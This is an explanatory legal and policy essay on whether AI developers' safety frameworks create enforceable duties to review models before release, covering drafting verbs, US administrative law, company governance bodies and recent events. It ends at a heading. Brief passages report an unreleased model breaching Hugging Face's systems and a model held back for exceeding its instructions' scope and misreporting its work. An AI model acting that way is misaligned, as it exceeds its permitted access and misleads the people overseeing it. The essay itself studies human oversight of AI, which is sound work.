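# Whether Commitments to Discretionary Review of AI Releases Create Enforceable Duties

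## What separates a duty to review from an option to review?

Before an AI company releases a new model, people inside or outside the company can examine it for dangerous abilities, such as walking a novice through making a biological weapon, and judge whether its safeguards are good enough. These reviews matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They inform the deployment decision, which is whether to release a model to outside users or use it widely inside the company. Some developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky counted three fairly detailed frameworks, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and sixteen companies that had announced broadly similar plans. Governments have since set up their own reviews.

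Most of the texts behind these arrangements permit some body to review models but do not require it to. As long as the body reviews every model, an option and a duty look the same. If it does not review one, it has broken a rule only if it had a duty, and the next question is whether anyone can enforce that duty.

An invented example makes this easier to follow. A developer has an internal safety committee, the Panel, and its safety framework contains one of the four clauses below. (An agency could write the same words into a regulation.)

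- (A) The Panel may review any release.
- (B) The Panel will consider whether to review each release.
- (C) The Panel will review each release that crosses threshold X before deployment.
- (D) No release without written approval.

### Power, duty and discretion

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) divided the loose term "right" into simpler elements, which the entry *Rights* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines with examples. An employee has a claim to her wages, which means that her employer owes her a duty to pay them. Someone who finds a shell on a beach has a privilege to pick it up, which means only that he has no duty to leave it there. A power is the ability to change what people owe each other or are free to do. A ship's captain uses a power when he orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, because the order gives the midshipman a new duty.

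Wording A gives the Panel a power like the captain's. By opening a review, the Panel would put the release team under a duty to hand over the model and answer questions. But the Panel need not open a review, just as the captain need not have the deck scrubbed. This privilege not to use the power, together with the power itself, makes up the Panel's discretion. A duty to review removes the privilege but leaves the power. A claim adds a person to whom the Panel or the developer owes the review. Promises ordinarily create claims held by the person who received the promise, but it is far from obvious who that is when a company posts a document on its website.

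George Christie (1986) remarked in *An Essay on Discretion* that everyone agrees discretion has something to do with choice, but that the consensus ends there. This section uses the plain account in Ombudsman Western Australia's *Good decision making and practices*, in which a decision-maker with discretion can choose whether to act, and whether to approve, refuse or approve with conditions. Ronald Dworkin used "strong discretion" for the extreme case in which no standards constrain the choice, as the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) recount. Most official discretion is weaker. *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, describes how an agency can abuse its discretion by making a permitted choice on a forbidden basis, such as a bribe. This differs from exceeding discretion, which means making a choice the law does not permit at all. So if the Panel skipped a review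 under wording A because a manager had bribed its chair, it would have done something wrong, even though it could have skipped the same review for an honest reason.

A power can also go unused (non-exercise) in two ways. The Panel may consider a release and decide not to review it, or it may never consider whether to review it. The words of A allow both.

### "May", "shall" and "will"

Official drafting guides distinguish duties from options by the verb used. In *Principles of Clear Writing*, the Office of the Federal Register's guide for people who write US regulations, "must" imposes an obligation, "may" indicates discretion and "will" makes a prediction. "Shall" also imposes an obligation, but readers can mistake it for a prediction, so the US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* advises against it.

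Courts begin in the same place. In *Kingdomware Techs., Inc. v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a law under which officials of the Department of Veterans Affairs "shall award" contracts to veteran-owned small firms whenever they can reasonably expect at least two such firms to bid and the price to be fair. Neighbouring subsections used "may", and the Court took the contrast as a sign that Congress meant "shall" as a command. It held that the department must check whether these conditions are met before it uses ordinary competition, even if it has already met its yearly targets for veteran-owned firms. This is a duty to check before acting, and wording C has much the same structure.

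The verb alone does not settle whether review is a duty or an option. Drafters are careless with it. A writer for the State Bar of Michigan found that 22 of the 78 uses of "shall" in one form contract were in clauses that granted discretion. Judges also consider the setting. In *Julius v. Lord Bishop of Oxford* (1880), about a bishop who declined to open an inquiry into a clergyman, the House of Lords accepted that permissive words confer only a power, but added that the power's purpose, or the people it exists to benefit, can create a duty to use it. Conversely, words that sound mandatory can leave room for discretion. The restraining order in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales*, a 2005 US Supreme Court case, came with an instruction that police "shall use every reasonable means" to enforce it, as *Castle Rock v. Gonzales and the Legal Obligations of Police* recounts. The majority found no true mandate,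 because police discretion has long existed alongside arrest laws that look mandatory.

"Will", the verb in both B and C, is the most ambiguous of these verbs. American federal drafters treat it as a forecast. Teaching slides from Tulane Law School describe a convention from Australia, Britain and Canada under which "will" can express a future contingency, the stronger party's obligation in a take-it-or-leave-it contract, or both sides' obligations in a delicate contract between equals. A developer that had skipped a review under C could therefore argue that it had described its plans without promising anything. A definitions clause would rule out that argument. The *Rules of word construction* in the municipal code of Talent, a small city in Oregon, expressly make "will" mandatory. The Maine Statutes' *Use of words* provides, for one title of the state's law, that "may" grants permission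 and creates no duty.

Wording D has a different gap, since it does not specify who must give the approval. The Office of the Federal Register recommends the active voice because it forces drafters to name who must act. For simplicity, suppose the approval in D must come from the Panel.

### Four demands

Someone unhappy about an unreviewed release might be asking for any of four things, which would place quite different burdens on the Panel.

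The smallest duty is to consider whether to hold a review, and B contains only that. The Panel complies with B if it discusses a release for two minutes and decides against a review, but breaches it if a model is released and the Panel never considers the question. B also sets no deadline, so the Panel could arguably comply by considering the matter a week after the release. An outsider who suspects a breach can't tell a considered refusal from neglect unless someone kept minutes.

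A duty to review goes further and requires the examination itself, whatever comes of it. Wording C creates this duty through a trigger, a stated fact that makes the review obligatory. Karnofsky's primer calls the same mechanism a "tripwire": if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place before anyone deploys it. Once a model crosses X, the Panel no longer has to decide whether it deserves a review. The developer breaks C if it deploys such a model without first starting a review. It does not break C if it holds the review, learns that the model is dangerous and releases it anyway.

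Most disputes under C would probably be about the trigger. Karnofsky points out that a model that seems to lack a capability in testing may show it when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools, and that some companies therefore leave a buffer below the threshold. A developer can also deny that the threshold covers the model. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9% on MASK, an honesty test for which the company had set itself a limit. xAI justified the release by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

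The next requirement is to give reasons. The New Law Journal reports a court saying that judges should give reasons so that the parties know why they won or lost, and because having to write reasons down concentrates the mind. The court also allowed exceptions, including the summary exercise of discretion, which is uncomfortably close to a quick decision not to review. Reasons would also give outsiders evidence that the Panel had considered the question. None of the four wordings requires reasons, not even D, which requires written approval.

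The last demand is for a particular result, such as that the Panel block the model. The law sometimes leaves an official only one permissible outcome. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which Justia reproduces, President John Adams had signed William Marbury's commission as a justice of the peace, and the Secretary of State still had to seal and record it. Chief Justice John Marshall called this a ministerial act, meaning that the law sets out precisely what the official must do, whereas the nomination had been entirely the president's choice. A safety review is nearly the opposite of sealing a commission, because the reviewers are there to exercise judgement. A demand for a fixed result is therefore the hardest of the four to justify, and none of A, B and C supports it.

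D reverses the default in A, so a release is blocked if the Panel stays silent, whereas under A it would go ahead. But D's prohibition applies to the release team, who break it by releasing a model without the signed document. The Panel can hardly break D, because it owes nobody an answer and can sign without having opened the model. D requires a signature and C requires an examination, so a developer could comply with either while flouting the other. A meets none of the four demands. Only the release team could break it, by shutting the Panel out of a review that the Panel had chosen to hold.

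### What a court requires

A claimant can prove that a duty to review was breached and still lose in court. In Marbury v. Madison, Marshall asked three questions: whether Marbury had a right to his commission, whether the law gave him a remedy, and whether that remedy was an order from the Supreme Court. Marbury won on the first two but lost on the third because the Constitution did not allow Congress to give the Court the authority he was relying on. A claimant who wants a court to enforce a review can fail on any of these questions, or on a fourth that has become more important since.

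The obligation must be definite enough for a judge to tell compliance from breach. Marshall contrasted specific duties on which individual rights depend with discretionary acts of the executive, which are "only politically examinable". Under wording C, a judge would have to find a fact and check a deadline, whereas under wording B the judge would have to assess a state of mind.

The claimant also needs standing, a personal stake in the dispute, though the requirements differ between legal systems. Under the US federal test, restated by the Supreme Court in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), claimants must show that they have suffered or will likely suffer an injury, that the defendant's conduct likely caused or will cause it, and that a court order would likely redress it. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had sued because the agency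 had relaxed its conditions on the abortion drug mifepristone. They neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the Court held unanimously that wanting to make a drug less available to other people does not give someone standing. The money the associations had spent on studies and petitions did not change this. The Court also rejected the argument that they should have standing because otherwise perhaps nobody could sue, answering that some issues may belong to the political process. Someone who fears a new model and wants an agency to hold it back from others is in much the same position as those doctors. A person whom the model has already injured can more easily show an injury, but must still connect it to the missing review.

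Reviewability is whether a court will examine a decision, or a failure to decide, at all. A court may decline to do so if it thinks the law leaves the choice wholly to the official. Judicial review supervises public bodies, so a claimant against a private developer would instead need a contract, a statute or a rule of company law that turns the clause into something a court can apply.

An enforceable duty also needs a useful remedy. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021) lists what a court can grant in judicial review: an order that compels an act, forbids one or sets a decision aside, a declaration of the legal position, an injunction, or damages. Courts grant these at their discretion, so a claimant who proves a breach may still get less than she asked for. If the Panel breaches a duty to consider a matter, the natural remedy is an order to consider it, after which the Panel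 can refuse again. A remedy may also come too late. The disputed services in *Kingdomware* ended in May 2013, and the ruling came in June 2016, too late to affect those contracts. The justices heard the case only because the same dispute was likely to arise again between the same parties and would again end too soon for a court to reach it. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, a late order to review could not call the copies back.

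### Enforcement without a court

People other than judges can make a reluctant Panel act. Hohfeld's scheme allows powers over other powers, as when an admiral relieves a captain of command. Directors might be able to order a review or replace the Panel's members, and trustees with the right to appoint directors might be able to replace the directors. An auditor could refuse to certify that the company had followed its framework. A regulator could demand the records and impose a fine, if a statute gave it those powers. An employee could force the question onto the agenda or report the failure to review to someone outside the company.

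Anyone enforcing a duty to review has to find out that no review took place, which is difficult because an omission leaves few traces. They also need the power to make a binding decision. Before Kingdomware went to court, it complained to the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, which agreed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had acted unlawfully and recommended that it look for qualified veteran-owned firms. The recommendation was not binding, and the department declined to follow it. The distinction between a duty and an option also applies to the enforcer. If a regulator "may" investigate a missed review, it can decline to do so unless someone else has the power to make it investigate.

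*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a survey of AI governance arrangements, rates developers' voluntary commitments poorly. It finds that the companies don't have to justify their safety decisions before any forum, and that they revise their commitments unilaterally. The unilateral revision may be the more serious problem. Hohfeld's remaining element, the immunity, is protection against having one's legal position changed by someone else, and the public has none against a company that can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, and The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* reports that version 3.0 moved away from the earlier promise to stop unilaterally when risks outran safeguards. A developer could likewise replace wording C with wording A the week before a release, and the Panel would then have no duty to breach.

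The finding that no forum exists is now somewhat too strong for the United States, where some states have passed laws. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law. Even if such a law gives a regulator real powers over a company, the company's own text may still give its reviewers a choice.

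## What do AI companies promise about internal review before a release?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to say what level of risk they would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The commitments were voluntary, and each company drafted its own framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of the resulting frameworks. The frameworks share capability thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards on deployment. They differ more on who must examine a model before its release, and on whether anyone can stop a chief executive who wants to release it regardless.

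### Anthropic

Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8, centres on Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic says it "will publish" one every three to six months. This is a real obligation, but it depends on the calendar, and Anthropic states that it will not publish a Risk Report with each new model.

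Anthropic has to analyse a release separately only if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. This is the policy's closest clause to wording C (the Panel will review each release that crosses threshold X before deployment). But Anthropic itself judges whether a model crosses this threshold, and the policy states no measure for doing so. The policy requires Anthropic to publish the analysis when it releases the model, so someone presumably writes it beforehand, but there is no earlier deadline. For models in internal use, the analysis can come up to 30 days after Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, and by then employees may have been working with it for weeks.

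Company specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. The officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", which resembles wording D (no release without written approval). But the policy does not define "relevant", and the officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, so the officer can decide that a release doesn't need approval.

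The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect directors, usually learn of the decision afterwards. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little danger because other developers' models already pose it. This requirement is a much stronger version of wording D because neither approver reports to the chief executive, but it applies only if someone decides that the argument's role was major.

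Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is alone at the frontier with a highly capable model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models can make such an argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Both promises depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors, and it may drop the first as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

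### OpenAI

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) describes how the company handles the most severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach.

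The main review clause of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses wording C. Before deployment, "every covered model undergoes" automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, then "reviews" the results and recommends what to do. The clause covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to outsiders, as well as agents for internal use that substantially advance the frontier. In doubtful cases, the group decides whether the framework applies. If a model reaches High capability, which OpenAI describes as the ability to "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", it "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment. OpenAI also undertakes to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, which gives outsiders more than they would get under any of the four wordings.

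Appendix B weakens much of this. It gives the final decision on every release to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". That sentence does not mention delay as a condition, and the framework has a separate fast track for emergencies. Even if the sentence is read narrowly, as permission to stop waiting for a slow group, the group's review could come after the decision it was supposed to inform. The chief executive can treat the group's review of the tests as optional, although the tests themselves are still required under wording C.

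Outside review is optional. OpenAI will arrange independent tests if it deems that a deployment warrants them and if they are "available and feasible". The Frontier Governance Framework makes the discretion more explicit with the words "may solicit". Both clauses are type A (the Panel may review any release).

The Frontier Governance Framework contains one sentence that appears to promise a specific result. If the remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". Like wording D, this sentence has no named actor. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B for details of who governs deployment, which leads back to the chief executive, who can proceed without the Safety Advisory Group.

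OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a blog post of November 18, again mixes mandatory and permissive language. It says the company is "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage", from research to internal use and from there to release. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is a blog post rather than a framework, and "may" could simply describe what happens with harder cases. Still, under the 2025 text the group reviews every covered deployment, so the newer wording is, if anything, looser.

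Both companies can rewrite their own policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The new version must be public by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, presents material ones to two boards "for oversight", and publishes them within 30 days. None of these procedures rules out a change just before a release, and outsiders might not learn of a change to the Frontier Governance Framework until a month later.

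### Google DeepMind and xAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) combines wordings C and D by calling for both an examination and an approval. It defines critical capability levels, and once a model reaches one, general release has to wait until the appropriate governance body within the company has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The company still chooses the body and decides whether a model has reached the level.

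Outsiders can more easily check whether a model passed when the trigger is a number, such as xAI's limit on an honesty test. But xAI alone decided which models had to take the test, and it declined to apply the limit to its coding model.

### Who can hold management to the text?

Three standing bodies could in principle make a reluctant chief executive hold a review or act on its findings. As OpenAI and Anthropic describe them, these bodies have quite different powers.

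| Body | What it can require | What it cannot require | Who can make it act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | More evidence for its own assessment | That leadership wait for its advice or follow it | Leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI board) | Reports and information; the full board may reverse a decision | The framework sets no clear limit | Nobody named in the framework |
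| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | An external review of a Risk Report | That the board keep the policy unchanged | Nobody named in the policy |

The Safety Advisory Group is the body most regularly involved with releases, but it has the least power over them. Management controls its membership and the staff whose work it depends on. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, the Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group no way to prevent such a change.

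OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, and its committee, formed in May 2024, oversees major model releases, according to the company's update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). But the framework says only that the committee "can review decisions" and the board "may reverse" them, and it specifies no event that would require either to review a particular release. The committee could therefore allow the release of a dangerous model without discussing it and still comply with the framework. The law may require more of directors than the framework does, because they have their own legal duties and OpenAI has given undertakings to state attorneys general.

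Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to having an enforceable power. According to Anthropic's version history, since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. If it requests a review, Anthropic "will conduct" one. In Hohfeld's terms, the trust has a power because its request places the company under a duty. The reviewers would see almost the entire report and could publish their conclusions, excluding confidential information.

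Even so, the trust may stay silent. An external review can also arrive late, because Anthropic only has to share the report with reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and trust review the report, and may require this later, but for now nothing requires it to delay a release for review.

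External review is compulsory, even if nobody requests it, when a Risk Report covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Sensibly, any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can find that the omissions are that serious. However, Anthropic decides whether the model is above the threshold.

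An approval requirement can fail when nobody enforces it, as an older arrangement shows. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 with an early form of GPT-4, without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the tests. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model and later confirmed that they had. If a release team ignores a rule of type D, the rule works only if someone objects and has the power to halt the release. Neither Appendix B nor the Frontier Governance Framework gives the joint board any role.

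### What the companies have done in practice

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or set a capability threshold at which it would pause development. Without those limits, management decides case by case how much risk is too much. The grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and they cover only the written frameworks, so a company with a poor one might still review its models carefully.

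*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures about keeping promises made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was about half of the available points. The average probably understates compliance somewhat, because a company that kept its promises without disclosing it would have scored badly. But the lack of disclosure is itself a problem if outsiders are supposed to notice a missed review.

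In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval to six months. The three-day delay was trivial, but the episode matters for enforcement because Anthropic found the breach, excused it and relaxed the rule without needing anyone else's agreement.

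In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to make an affirmative case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Although the policy did not require it to, Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised at an earlier launch. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

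OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how little a company's forecast of its own conduct binds it. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical capability, the level above High. On August 18, 2026, the company said that a rewrite was under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed that Astra was Critical, and its link to the framework still led to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI had not broken a promise, because the framework said "we expect" and did not commit the company to an update.

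A few weeks later, the same company used its discretion cautiously and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it did so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and for telling users about the work it had done. This is decent evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a commercially valuable release. It is weaker evidence of a duty, since the company set the bar and could have lowered it.

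On November 16, 2026, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. Their access includes source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the September 12 pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the access of an employee.

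Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo wants to use an employee's statement that it cannot establish independently, OpenAI must first attest to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so publicly. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to suppress an unfavourable finding. The assessments focus on training and internal use, and approving individual releases is not part of the assessors' role.

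### Employees

Employees are often the only people who would know that a review never happened, and OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on them to report it. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework, and the company promises to "track and appropriately investigate" it. Staff can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Reports. It also offers more than one recipient for complaints, updates its board on the complaints every quarter, and promises to protect people who complain from retaliation.

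On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cites a "breach of trust" and says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

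Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right, but neither framework covers this kind of dispute well. OpenAI's clause on raising concerns deals with reports inside the company, whereas Korbak and OpenAI disagreed over contact with an outside evaluator. Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement terms, which forbid people to criticise the company, to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. That promise does not cover rules against disclosing confidential information, which is the kind of rule OpenAI invoked. An employee who wanted to prove that a company had skipped a review would quite likely need confidential documents.

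### Should management keep the choice?

The companies' best argument for discretion is that nobody yet knows how to write the right rule. Anthropic says that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that its earlier lists of required controls proved too rigid. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, so its decisions on thresholds reflect "holistic judgment". A rigid rule can also waste effort. Anthropic found that its three-month schedule pushed teams into frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones.

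Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision containing this clause split safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all. Before the revision, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

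Critics reply that flexible standards are hard to fail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, approves of the kinds of safeguard against misuse that OpenAI lists but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more favourable, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But it also notes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

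The argument from uncertain science seems right about standards and outcomes, but it does little to justify making the review itself optional. If nobody can say in advance which models are dangerous, that is a reason to examine each of them, and a company can require that review while leaving the standard open. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while calling full safety cases an aspiration.

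Speed is a better reason for limiting what reviewers can do, since a committee should not be able to block a release by never meeting. A deadline would prevent that. OpenAI instead lets the chief executive go ahead without the committee, even when the committee is prompt and the chief executive expects to dislike its answer. Competition is the pressure most likely to tempt a company to cut a review short. Anthropic partly recognises this in its policy, which requires the board and the trust, as well as the chief executive, to approve a decision that rests largely on what rivals are doing.

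## When can a US court order an agency to use a power it has left unused?

Few people can hold a chief executive to account for skipping a review that the company promised in its safety framework. The head of a US federal agency is answerable to more people, because Congress lets them sue an agency over conduct that harms them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how judges review them, counts a "failure to act" as a kind of agency action. Even so, judges seldom order an agency to use a power it has left unused.

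A claimant must meet several requirements in the Act before a court can grant relief. Section 702 lets anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by agency action sue. Section 704 limits most claims to final action, which roughly means that the agency has finished deciding and that its decision has legal effects. Section 701(a) excludes cases in which another statute bars review, as happens with the Patent Office's refusals to hear certain challenges to patents, and cases in which the law commits the action to the agency's discretion. If the agency has stayed silent, the claimant needs section 706(1), which lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". If the agency has formally refused a request, the claimant can challenge the refusal under section 706(2), which lets a court set aside an action that is arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

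### "No law to apply"

Section 706(2) lets judges correct abuses of discretion, but section 701(a)(2) bars them from reviewing actions that the law has committed to agency discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading case on unused enforcement powers, Justice William Rehnquist reconciled the two provisions by drawing on *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). In that case, local citizens sued after the Secretary of Transportation approved an interstate highway through a park in Memphis. The Court held that it could review the approval because the statute supplied a standard: the Secretary "shall not approve" a project on public parkland unless there is no feasible alternative. It described the exception for discretion as very narrow, covering only statutes so broad that there is "no law to apply". Under such a statute, Rehnquist reasoned, a judge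 has no standard for telling a proper use of discretion from an abuse of it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* (2020) describes two cases in which claimants had no such standard to rely on. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Director of the CIA dismissed an employee for being gay, under a statute that allowed dismissal whenever the Director "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable". The condition was the Director's own opinion, which a judge could not check, so the Court would hear only constitutional objections. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service closed a programme for disabled children that it had funded from a lump sum. The Court held that agencies traditionally decide for themselves how to spend a lump sum. An agency that funded its AI reviews this way could probably stop them to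 save money, unless a statute required it to continue.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Webster*, thought the test exempted too few agency decisions, since it left out many that courts traditionally refuse to review. Some scholars argue that it exempts too many, because judges can recognise an abuse of discretion without a statutory standard, for instance when an agency reverses a policy without explaining why. The scholars have a point, since a decision made in return for a bribe is an abuse of discretion whatever the statute says.

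### The prisoners and the FDA

The claimants in *Chaney* were prisoners whom Texas and Oklahoma had sentenced to death by lethal injection. They petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved the drugs for medical purposes but not for executions. The prisoners argued that untrained staff would probably administer the drugs and that death might not be quick or painless. They also argued that the states' use of the drugs broke labelling rules and that the drugs needed fresh approval as "safe and effective" for killing people. They asked the agency to put warnings on the labels, write to manufacturers and prisons, seize the drugs and recommend prosecutions.

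The FDA's Commissioner refused, doubting that the agency had jurisdiction over executions and adding that even if it did, it could decline to act under its "inherent discretion". The agency generally acted against unapproved uses of drugs only if they seriously endangered public health or involved a blatant fraud. A divided appeals court found the refusal irrational, partly because the FDA had already claimed jurisdiction over drugs used to euthanize animals. The Supreme Court reversed, and all nine justices agreed on the result.

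Courts normally presume that they may review what an agency has done. Rehnquist held that they should presume the opposite when an agency decides not to enforce the law. Before it pursues a violation, an agency has to consider whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether its staff would be better used elsewhere, and it knows more about these things than a judge does. An agency that declines to act also generally isn't coercing anyone, so it doesn't infringe the liberty and property that courts often have to protect. When an agency does act, the judge has something definite to examine. Rehnquist added that deciding not to enforce the law resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which has long belonged to the executive.

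Congress can rebut the presumption by giving the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. The prisoners could not find any. The statute merely "authorized" the FDA to conduct examinations and investigations. It also prohibited the sale of new drugs without approval, but the Court considered this irrelevant, since a ban on what companies may do does not oblige an agency to enforce it. The prisoners' other hope was a policy statement in which the FDA had described itself as "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses. The Court found the statement vague, and pointed out that it accompanied a rule the FDA had never adopted. (Regulations that an agency has properly adopted can bind it under a separate doctrine, the *Accardi* rule.)

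The statute in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975) contained guidelines that limited the agency's discretion. It said that when a union member complained about a union election, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" and, on finding probable cause to believe that someone had broken the law, "shall" bring a civil action. The Secretary investigated, decided not to sue, and had to defend that decision in court. Rehnquist distinguished the case from *Chaney* because, he wrote, this statute "quite clearly withdrew discretion from the agency". But the union member won only limited review, in which the Secretary had to explain the refusal and a judge would ordinarily read only that explanation and ask whether it was irrational.

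### Can a habit become a duty?

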